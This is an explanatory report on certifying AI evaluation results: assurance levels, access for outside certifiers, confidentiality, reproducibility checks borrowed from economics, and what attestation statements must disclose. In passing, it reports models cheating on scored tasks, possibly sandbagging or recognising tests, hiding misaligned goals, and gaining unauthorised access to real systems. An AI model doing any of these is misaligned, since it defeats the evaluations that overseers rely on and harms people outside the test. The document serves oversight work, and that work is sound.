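They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult to achieve at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

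In the biology case, an AAL-1 auditor would mostly run its own tests and accept the developer's account of how it got the 38%. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's evaluations, check that the tested model was the one the company released, and have a fair chance of discovering that the company had picked its favourable run. These checks matter more for certifying an undisclosed result, because AAL-1 gives the public a second measurement but only a weak check on the developer's own result.

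An accountant can give limited or reasonable assurance on the same claim, even one as narrow as a single score. The AALs, by contrast, change the claim as well as the amount of checking, moving from one AI system at AAL-1 towards the risk posed by the whole company at higher levels. A certifier could therefore take a few weeks to reach reasonable assurance that a developer had counted 76 successes, and still be far from meeting AAL-3.

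The two systems also treat dishonesty differently. The IAASB counts an intentional falsehood as a misstatement at either level, and certifiers must ask about suspected ones. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are less likely to detect fraud than honest mistakes, and design AAL-4 to catch a company that is actively cheating. Cheating needs special treatment under the audit risk model because, if the people running the test want a false result, their own controls give no protection and control risk is 1. Detection risk also rises because the certifier's evidence comes from the same people.

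The names could mislead accountants in particular. AAL-1 offers "limited" assurance and AAL-2 "moderate" assurance, but the Center for Audit Quality notes that the US regulator's interim standards use "moderate" for the level other accountants call limited. The conclusions Brundage and colleagues suggest don't match the accounting levels either. Their example for AAL-1 is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, which resembles limited assurance. For AAL-2, it is that the auditor reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. This is more like a report on agreed-upon procedures, because readers must decide what the facts imply about danger. If readers already struggle with two levels, certifiers will probably need to explain these four, with their partly familiar names, in plain terms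 every time they use them.

### Certifying without settled criteria

More checking helps only if the certifier has a standard to check against, and much AI risk assessment, including for biological risks, has no agreed standard. One could therefore object that assurance is premature, because it would give an appearance of precision to thresholds that companies made up.

Without suitable criteria, according to the IAASB, "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". Under the accounting rules, a certifier that sees in advance that the criteria are unsuitable must refuse the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. A certifier that finds this out later must consider withdrawing, and if it continues, it can't give a clean conclusion. A developer can't solve the problem by choosing limited assurance, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable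 assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

But criteria can be suitable even if not everybody accepts them. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Either measure may be suitable if readers can see which one the company used. A certifier can also limit its work to the part of a subject that has suitable criteria, provided it makes clear that its conclusion doesn't cover the rest.

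Companies already do something similar with sustainability reports. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information for 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance over at least part of it, according to Center for Audit Quality figures cited in the Journal of Accountancy. The field is only now getting its own international assurance standard, ISSA 5000, which applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025).

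The objection therefore rules out certifying that the model poses little biological risk, but not certifying its score under published rules. The difficulty is greater at higher AALs because they involve conclusions about a whole company's risk, where the criteria are least settled. An auditor with complete access for several years could establish in great detail what a company did and still lack an agreed standard for calling it safe.

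Better criteria would also let the certifier check elicitation. A careless test would satisfy published rules that covered only how to mark answers. The rules could also require ten attempts at each task, a specified set of tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. A developer that skipped any of these would then have misstated its result, and the certifier could find this in the logs. Such rules would set a minimum effort but couldn't guarantee that the testers were skilled, so the certifier would still need experts who could try the tasks themselves.

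## What the certifier must be allowed to see

The developer must hand over its logs before a certifier can check them for skipped steps. Different errors show up in different records, so the access a certifier needs depends on which questions it will answer in its statement. For the 200 secret biology tasks, it would need most of the following.

| Question | What the certifier needs | Errors it can expose |
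|---|---|---|
| Did the developer test the model it released? | Version records and settings for both | An earlier, weaker or differently configured model |
| Do the tasks measure the right ability? | The tasks and the answer key | Broken, ambiguous or irrelevant tasks |
| Why did the model fail or succeed? | Full transcripts, with the model's written reasoning | Refusals, cheating or software faults that look like ordinary results |
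| What can the model do without safeguards? | A version that doesn't refuse | A low score that reflects refusals, not inability |
| Did the developer count correctly? | The scoring code and the original marks | Bugs and inconsistent marking |
| Does the claim rely on staff opinion? | Private interviews | Dissent, or pressure to change an answer |
| What else did the developer run? | Logs of every run, including abandoned ones | Selective reporting |

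A certifier that works over a remote connection sends questions to the developer's server and can't tell which model answers them. On the developer's premises, it could check whether the tested and released models are the same by computing a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file does. It would have to compare the system prompt, tools and other settings separately, because they can change the score even when the model stays the same. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change considerably in the weeks before release, so the version evaluators receive may differ from the one customers get.

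Access to the tasks matters because faulty ones can make a model look weaker than it is. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it read failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The change was small compared with the margin of error and didn't alter METR's conclusion, but nobody could have identified those tasks from the scores alone.

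Access to transcripts can matter a great deal. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. A certifier that saw only the marks could have confirmed the arithmetic behind any of them, but could not have checked which attempts involved cheating.

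To find runs that the developer left out, such as the one that scored 54%, the certifier would need the logs from every time staff ran the tasks. Ideally it would check them against a record that the testing team doesn't control, such as the company's computing bills.

### Access levels and the EU code

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three access levels for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

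| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Questions and answers, written reasoning, versions without safeguards | Further training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities behind each output word | Full access to the model's internal calculations |
| The developer's own tests | Assertions about them | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

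These levels suit a tester better than a certifier. Someone who wants to confirm the 38% needs the full reports and transcripts provided at AL3, but could manage with AL1 model access or less. Someone asking whether the model could have scored higher would also want to train it further, which requires at least AL2. Charnock and colleagues don't expect companies to offer the same level in every row, which would allow such combinations.

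Deeper access can make an evaluation less likely to miss or exaggerate a dangerous ability. Evaluators with little access may miss one because they never find the prompt that brings it out, and evaluators with little time can't rerun a test that exaggerated one. However, access also creates security risks. An evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's design from its output probabilities, or use a version without safeguards to attack someone. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

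Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, logging what they open, and showing them the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach", based on practice in other industries such as finance and medicine, not on a count of leaks by AI evaluators. The trade-off is different for a certifier, who needs the transcripts, which may contain the dangerous biology itself, but doesn't need the model's internal calculations, which expose the most about its design and do nothing to confirm a count.

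The EU's code of practice leaves much of this to judgement. It calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they acknowledge that other readings are possible. The code does not specify which models call for which standard. Under the code, evaluators should also get test sets and past results only "as appropriate". A developer could therefore give an outsider generous access to the model, withhold the transcripts of its own tests, and argue that it had followed the code.

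The code is more specific about time and gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

### What private answers changed

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR the full draft of a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR asked more than two dozen questions, some of which took several rounds of messages. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a revised version from 3 March, notes where the private answers changed METR's opinion.

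Several of Anthropic's answers reassured METR. METR had raised a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic shared more results from its scan of the tasks for such incentives. It also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that a basic human check had found nothing more worrying in those. METR downgraded the concern to minor. METR also dropped an objection that Anthropic hadn't analysed why Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety research tasks than earlier models, after Anthropic explained the cause. The review doesn't include that explanation.

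Other answers weakened Anthropic's case. METR learned privately that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a hidden side task had flawed methods, and that the model probably performed worse than Anthropic had reported. This made the model slightly less worrying, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed flaws in Anthropic's other experiments. Private details about the model's scale and training also contributed to METR's view that the good behaviour of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was not strong evidence about Opus 4.6.

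Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of the 16 participants thought it could. But five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them but couldn't tell how much without a fuller description of it. A certifier could interview those five people privately and ask why they changed their answers.

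More access would not have resolved every doubt. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its assessment. METR rated the information on this claim as sufficient but marked its agreement "Uncertain". METR expected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, in which case good behaviour in them would prove little. Removing that doubt would probably have required better experiments.

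METR agreed overall that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Part of its confidence came from public evidence, since it said it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

By 3 March Anthropic had also revised the report in response to the review, and these revisions led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the earlier one, which covers the report as METR first received it. If a certifier publishes only its review of the corrected version, readers can't tell how many errors the developer missed on its own.

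### Answers taken on trust

METR knew about the flawed experiment because Anthropic told it. METR has since spent eleven weeks inside the company, but outside evaluators have often had to rely on what a developer chooses to tell them. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it tried to make this reliance more systematic by giving the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

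METR used OpenAI's assertions in the same way for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of them. Among other things, OpenAI asserted that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities in the model;
- training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically;
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.

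METR wrote that it had assumed these statements were true without independently verifying them. If any of them were false, METR could have measured the wrong thing. A certifier with enough access could check most of them by reading the training code, trying the company's internal tools and searching its unpublished results.

A checklist works best against honest mistakes. An employee who has to confirm that no contradictory evidence exists may look for it and find some. A developer determined to mislead would give the same answers whether or not they were true, so the answers should not reassure anyone who suspects deception. Even with an honest developer, "no known evidence" means little if nobody searched. Unlike a general promise to cooperate, though, the checklist produces specific written statements that somebody could later show to be false.

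OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also wrote that traditional testing before release can't establish whether a model has simply learned to avoid detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a step toward such access, covering the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and some nonpublic information about how the companies use them.

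### Government testers with security clearances

An AI developer may not be allowed to know what a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons looks like, so Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Starting in April 2024, NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

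The public learned little about the result. Anthropic later said the NNSA had given it a list of warning signs at a classification level its staff could see. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic published no comparable figures for what Claude itself had revealed.

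Even the published figures need careful reading. The classifier labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a perfect score on 80 is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3.7%. In real use, where almost all conversations are harmless, the classifier did raise some false alarms, for example about news from the Middle East.

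The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests models more broadly. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified environments. The announcement gives the number of evaluations but no findings. NIST describes the purpose as informing the government and encouraging voluntary improvements, neither of which requires a public conclusion.

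CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have also examined the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the companies gave the institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of the design, known weaknesses and internal scores. This is closer to what a certifier needs than the access most private evaluators get. The institutes also published a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, so official testers can publish findings when they choose to.

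A security clearance lets a certifier see classified results, but the criteria for judging them can be secret too. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, set up classified benchmarking of models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, but they work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which also contains the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of developers than of the government.

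The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to release key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. If a government tester announced that a model had passed under unpublished criteria, the public would not know what standard the model had met.

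A cleared certifier's work also depends on political relations. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, an NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. If such a review ended the testing on nuclear questions, few other organisations could take it over.

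### Keeping the developer's secrets

A certifier that sees all this becomes a target. METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Under the strictest rules, only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal something. Employees should also avoid sweeping remarks about what AI companies can or can't do, except in official communications. These rules protect developers, but they also mean the people who know most about unreleased models must be careful about joining public debate on them.

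METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that tested these arrangements. In one, in March 2026, attackers found an application that a researcher had put online from a personal account. A fault had silently disabled its login check, and the attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its ordinary evaluations also use a lot of computing, and the key had no spending limit. The separation between projects limited the damage, because the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

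The separation failed in the second incident, in May, when METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only material on non-sensitive models, but someone had included some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. Attackers who were probing METR's systems at the time had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or read anything private. METR has since hired a security lead, isolated its public services and increased its monitoring.

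Certifiers may also have to contain the models they test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes cases in 2026 where models running without cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a third-party test environment was misconfigured.

METR's near misses involved model outputs and a stolen key. Leaked answers to the biology tasks could do more harm, and monitoring could not undo the leak. The certifier could read all such material at the developer's offices and take nothing away. But it would then have fewer records to defend its conclusion against a challenge, and the developer would hold the only full copy of the evidence.

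## Re-running the analysis: certificates for research on confidential data

Economists who study tax or health records also need outsiders to check their results without taking the data away. Governments let accredited researchers use such records only inside secure computer systems, so a journal's referees can't repeat the analysis. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) described a solution in which a specialised agency, accredited by the data's owners, re-runs the researcher's code on the confidential data and certifies that it produces the published results.

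A result is reproducible if the same data and code give the same answer, and replicable if a new study of the same question gives a consistent answer. Lars Vilhuber, data editor of the American Economic Association, uses these definitions in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality* (2023). The agency certifies only that a result is reproducible.

### How cascad checks a paper

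Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded the agency, a French nonprofit called cascad, in 2019. It works with CASD, a secure data centre that hosts confidential records from the French statistics office, the central bank and various ministries. Researchers log in through a terminal with a fingerprint reader and can't print, copy or transfer files from it. *The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD)*, by the centre's director (Gadouche, 2019), explains that a referee who wanted to check a result used to have to get accreditation from a government committee and travel to the centre to enrol. This could take months, and no referee did it.

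To get a certificate, the author sends cascad the paper, the code and a README file. cascad's *Guidelines for Authors* (2019) ask for a README that names the datasets, lists the software with version numbers, and explains which program to run on which data. CASD then sets up a virtual machine, a simulated computer on its own servers, with the author's code and a copy of the raw data the author used. This machine is separate from the one the author used, and an accredited cascad reviewer can access it only during the certification.

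The reviewer recreates the author's computing environment and runs all the code. Pérignon, in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, describes recreating the environment as one of the hardest parts of the job. The reviewer then compares every number in the tables, and the position and shape of every curve in the figures, with the author's results and reports any discrepancies. According to Gadouche, Hurlin and colleagues, in *Research Reproducibility with Confidential Data*, the reviewer and an editor from the research field then agree on a rating, the highest being RRR.

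CASD then closes the virtual machine and stores the encrypted code and data for five years. If somebody later disputes the certificate, the evidence still exists outside the author's control.

The process should take at most four weeks, according to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*. cascad charges €500, and CASD charges €2,000 for its part after a project's first certificate. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the lightest AI audit would cost at least $300,000. cascad's fee is low partly because it has public funding and partly because it checks a narrow claim. Even so, demand has been modest, and CASD reports just over 30 certifications on its data since the pilot.

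cascad's *Reproducibility Certificate* (2021) for the finance paper *Non-Standard Errors* is a typical example of what the public gets, although the data for that paper did not come from CASD. The first page gives the rating, RRR, with the words "Perfectly reproducible", and the next lists no major concerns. A report follows with the computer and software versions, and with the original and reproduced versions of 18 tables and five figures. Readers can compare them for themselves. They couldn't do this for an AI test if the developer withheld the score as well as the tasks.

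Within five months of cascad issuing the certificate, its two founders posted a paper they had written with eight of the nine authors named on the certificate. This connection matters less for a mechanical comparison than it would for a judgement about danger.

cascad publishes a certificate only if the author agrees and the results match closely enough, so a failed attempt can stay private, much like a silent exit from an AI assessment. It probably does less harm here. A wrong number will fail every time until the author corrects it, whereas a false claim about an AI model may eventually get past a certifier who makes a mistake.

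### Checks for economics journals

The American Economic Association (AEA) has its data editor verify results before its journals publish them. He first turned to cascad because a paper used restricted French data that he couldn't access. By 2024 cascad had done about 80 checks for the AEA and Britain's Royal Economic Society, often on data the authors could share.

In these checks, cascad only writes a report, and the data editor decides whether the paper passes. Pérignon considers this division of roles crucial because an outside verifier may not know the standards of the field. The journal also requires the check, so an author with an awkward result can't decline it as they could a voluntary certificate.

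Sharing one accredited verifier saves a great deal of work. Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles in 91 journals that used CASD data. Without a shared verifier, each journal would have needed its own accreditation. He also cites an estimate that 12 leading economics journals could cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330 by sharing a single team. The same argument applies to AI tests that only people with security clearances may see.

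*Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023) describes a different division of work at Portugal's central bank, where outside researchers write their code using deliberately altered data and bank staff then run it on the original data. An AI certifier could similarly write its own scoring program using harmless sample tasks and have the developer's staff run it on the hazardous ones. The certifier would need a way to make sure that the staff ran the program unchanged.

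### How often results reproduce

In the 1980s the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* began asking authors for their data and programs. Pouzat (2021) says in *La Recherche Reproductible* that outsiders could reproduce only 2 of the 54 empirical papers the journal published from 1982 to 1984, and 14 of 62 from a later period. The journal relied on authors' goodwill and did not require them to explain how to run their code.

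Later studies found higher reproduction rates, but still far from 100%. *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues, 2024) covers 168 research teams that each answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions, which gave 1,008 results. When cascad reran the teams' code on the same data, it got exactly the same result only 52% of the time. The main obstacles were bugs, poor documentation and limits on computing power. *Reproducible Science* (Menkveld, 2023) gives a failure rate of 29.1% for the same project, so many of the results that didn't match exactly were presumably close.

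Work by better programmers and by teams that made more effort was more likely to reproduce, while complicated code and extreme results were less likely to. Neither seniority nor peer reviewers' ratings had any apparent relation to reproducibility. The researchers were strongly overconfident about their own work. If AI evaluators are similar, a developer's reputation and its sincere belief in a score are poor substitutes for checking the score.

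Checkers also reproduce results much more often when they receive more of the original material. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, tested 145 papers and reproduced 53% of them exactly and 72% at least approximately. These figures were 75% and 88% when checkers had the authors' data and code, but only 11% and 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. A certifier should therefore ask for the original transcripts and scoring program, because a description of them is often not enough.

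Miske and colleagues decided in advance that, for most statistics, "approximately" reproduced meant within 15% of the original figure. That rule would work for a model that scored 38% against a threshold of 50%, since the highest acceptable figure would be 43.7%. It would not work for a model that scored 45%, because a certifier who got almost 52%, which is over the threshold, would still have to call the result reproduced.

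People who re-run an analysis make mistakes too. *The reliability of replications* reports on 85 teams that tried to reproduce the same published results and got noticeably different answers. If a certifier can't match a developer's score, it should show the developer its work before concluding that the score is wrong.

### What a matching number doesn't prove

A top rating from cascad means that running the paper's code on its data reproduces the paper's numbers, but not that the data are sound or that the paper's conclusions follow from them. 4TU.ResearchData in the Netherlands warns users of its similar scheme, *CODECHECK*, that the check does not assess scientific correctness or code quality.

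In 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of chloroquine and deaths from COVID-19, and its authors retracted it two weeks later. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* quotes their explanation that the company Surgisphere would not give independent reviewers the full dataset. A certifier with access to the data could have re-run the analysis, but even an exact match with the published results would not have shown that the patient records were genuine.

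A flawed analysis can also pass a re-run. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a well-known paper in 2010 on public debt and economic growth. Three other economists later worked through the spreadsheet behind it and found coding errors, selectively excluded data and an unusual way of weighting the averages. Re-running the spreadsheet would presumably have reproduced the published figures, errors included.

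*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) re-examined 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and reproduced about 85% of the published claims. To test robustness, the researchers then made other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as which people to include. Only 72% of the statistically significant estimates, those unlikely to be due to chance alone, stayed significant and pointed in the same direction. More experienced teams found lower robustness, which suggests that less experienced ones missed problems. The sample favoured journals with strict policies, so typical rates may be lower.

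### Re-scoring the biology tasks

The same procedure could work for the 200 secret biology tasks. The certifier would run the developer's scoring program on the stored transcripts and answer key, then compare the output with the announced 38%. This would reveal whether somebody had copied the figure from an earlier model's results, or whether the program counted 82 successes rather than the 76 that 38% implies.

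However, re-running a program also reproduces its bugs. Suppose the program marks an answer wrong whenever its units differ from the answer key's, and this happened to 26 correct answers. The model solved 102 tasks, or 51%, but the program will return 38% every time. Under cascad's approach, this false score could earn the top rating. To find the bug, the certifier would have to re-score the transcripts independently, by hand or with a new program based on the published rules. Re-scoring a sample may be enough, as with other scoring errors. Neither re-running the program nor re-scoring the transcripts would expose weak elicitation or a badly chosen test.

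cascad also has an advantage that AI certifiers usually lack. CASD gets its data from public bodies and gives the reviewer a copy directly, so the author can't tamper with the raw data. An AI developer produces the transcripts, stores them and hands them over, so it could leave out the run that scored 54%.

The developer could reduce this problem by registering every run with an outsider at the start and sending the transcripts to an independent archive at the end. If the transcripts are too hazardous to share, it could send a hash of them instead. The certifier could then tell whether a run was missing or whether somebody had later changed the transcripts.

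### Random answers, retired models and model graders

Most economic analyses should give the same answer every time they are run. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so giving it the 200 tasks again will probably produce a different score even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the model always solves 60 of the tasks, never solves 108, and solves each of the other 32 half the time. On average it solves 76, but it will solve exactly 76 in only about 14% of runs. In 95% of runs it will solve between 71 and 81, a score of 35.5% to 40.5%. A certifier that re-runs the model should therefore decide beforehand how big a difference it will accept.

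Knowing the normal variation also helps the certifier judge suspicious results. In this example the model can never solve more than 92 tasks, or 46%, so luck cannot explain the abandoned run that scored 54%. Something about the model, the prompts or the tools must have changed, and the certifier should ask what it was.

Once a developer retires a model, the certifier can still re-score the old transcripts but can't test the model again unless the developer has kept a copy. A five-year archive like CASD's could hold the model, prompts, tools and transcripts together. But if the model searched the web during the test, some of the pages it read will have changed.

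Transparency Certified proposes certifying the original run so that no re-run is needed. For an AI test, the certifier would have to observe or log the run as it happened. This would work even if the model later ceased to exist, and it would make an abandoned run harder to hide. But the developer would have to involve the certifier before anybody knew the score.

Developers often use a second model to mark long answers, and this grader may also give different marks on different runs or become unavailable. Even a perfectly consistent grader may be wrong. If it rejected 30% of correct answers and accepted 2% of incorrect ones, a total of 76 out of 200 would mean that the model had solved about 106 tasks, or 53%, yet rerunning the grader would again give about 76. The certifier could estimate both error rates by having biologists mark a random sample of accepted and rejected answers without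 seeing the grader's marks. This check would matter even more if the developer had replaced the grader, because comparing the two graders' marks wouldn't show which was right when they disagreed.

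## What an attestation statement has to say

After checking the transcripts, marks and logs, the certifier has to describe its work to people who will see none of them. Its statement can mislead those readers even if every sentence in it is true. The certifier may have checked a narrower claim than readers assume, tested an earlier model, worked for only an afternoon, or let the developer edit the text. Readers can rule these possibilities out only if the statement includes the information listed below. The wordings in the list refer to the 200 secret biology tasks.

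| What readers need | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee and parties | "To whom it may concern" | "To regulators and buyers. The developer made the claim and we examined it" |
| Exact claim | "The model performed safely" | "The model solved 76 of 200 tasks, below the 50% threshold" |
| Model version and dates | "The latest model" | "Build 2.0.4, tested on 8–10 September 2026" |
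| Criteria, and who set them | "Industry best practice" | "The developer's published scoring rules and its own 50% threshold" |
| Procedures and elicitation effort | "Extensive testing" | "We marked all 200 transcripts again and reran 30 failed tasks" |
| Access given and refused | "Appropriate access" | "We saw every transcript. The developer refused us run logs from before September" |
| Assurance level | "We verified the results" | "We examined the claim for reasonable assurance" |
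| Results withheld, and why | "Some details are confidential" | "The tasks stay secret because they contain hazardous biology" |
| Limits and expiry | "AI is changing quickly" | "This statement does not cover later versions and lapses on 1 April 2027" |
| Conflicts of interest | "We are independent" | "The developer paid us a fixed fee. Nobody on our team owns its shares" |
| Approval rights over the text | "We prepared this with the developer" | "The developer could remove hazardous text but could not block publication" |
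| Conclusion and signature | "We are confident in the results" | "In our opinion the claim is fairly stated, except for ...", with a name and date |

### The claim, the model and the criteria

Naming the addressee lets readers tell whether the certifier was writing for people like them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need to know about specific weaknesses. If the certifier has written a longer report for one of these groups, it should say so in the public statement. Naming the parties also makes clear that the developer is still responsible for its own score.

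The certifier should quote the developer's claim word for word, because a small difference in the test can change the result. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version that requires the model to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* A certifier could have confirmed that the two models scored the same on the version OpenAI reported, but not that they were equally good at virology.

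Readers also need to know what kind of claim the developer is making. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. A comparison should test every model under the same conditions, whereas a test of what one model can do should give it the best tools a capable user would have. If the statement doesn't specify the kind of claim, readers can't tell whether the model scored 38% with those tools or under conditions chosen for a fair comparison.

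A version number is not enough to identify what the developer tested. OpenAI's list also includes the model's reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and harness (the software that lets the model use tools and keep track of a long task). The certifier should also name any models that readers might wrongly assume it covered. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and METR notes that it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

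Readers need to know who set the criteria and when, because a developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the score can always pass. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, therefore calls for developers to state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. It also calls for them to state what would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered those conditions in advance. None of the three company reports in the comparison study gave specific conditions of this sort.

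A score can also mislead if readers have nothing to compare it with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only with those of other Gemini models. The study added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. A certifier could have confirmed every number in Google's chart, and readers would still not have known how Gemini compared with experts.

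### The work behind the conclusion

A description of the procedures shows readers which errors the certifier could have caught. For a test of ability, it should include how hard the testers tried to get a high score. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to call such a result a lower bound. In the biology case, readers would find 38% much less reassuring if they knew the score was still rising when the testers stopped.

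Testers also tend to adjust their prompts as they go. *Best Practice*, issued in July 2026 by the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Even if the prompts are secret, a certifier can publish how many versions the developer tried and how much the score changed.

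The certifier should also explain how it checked for refusals, faulty tasks, cheating and signs that the model was holding back. A reassuring result may need a caveat. Apollo Research told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that high scores might have unwelcome consequences, and the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed signs that it recognised it was being tested. OpenAI argues that readers are better off knowing both.

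A list of what the certifier saw omits what it asked for and didn't get. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days inside OpenAI investigating an incident. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. Readers who knew only about the six days on site would probably have assumed that the investigators could do both.

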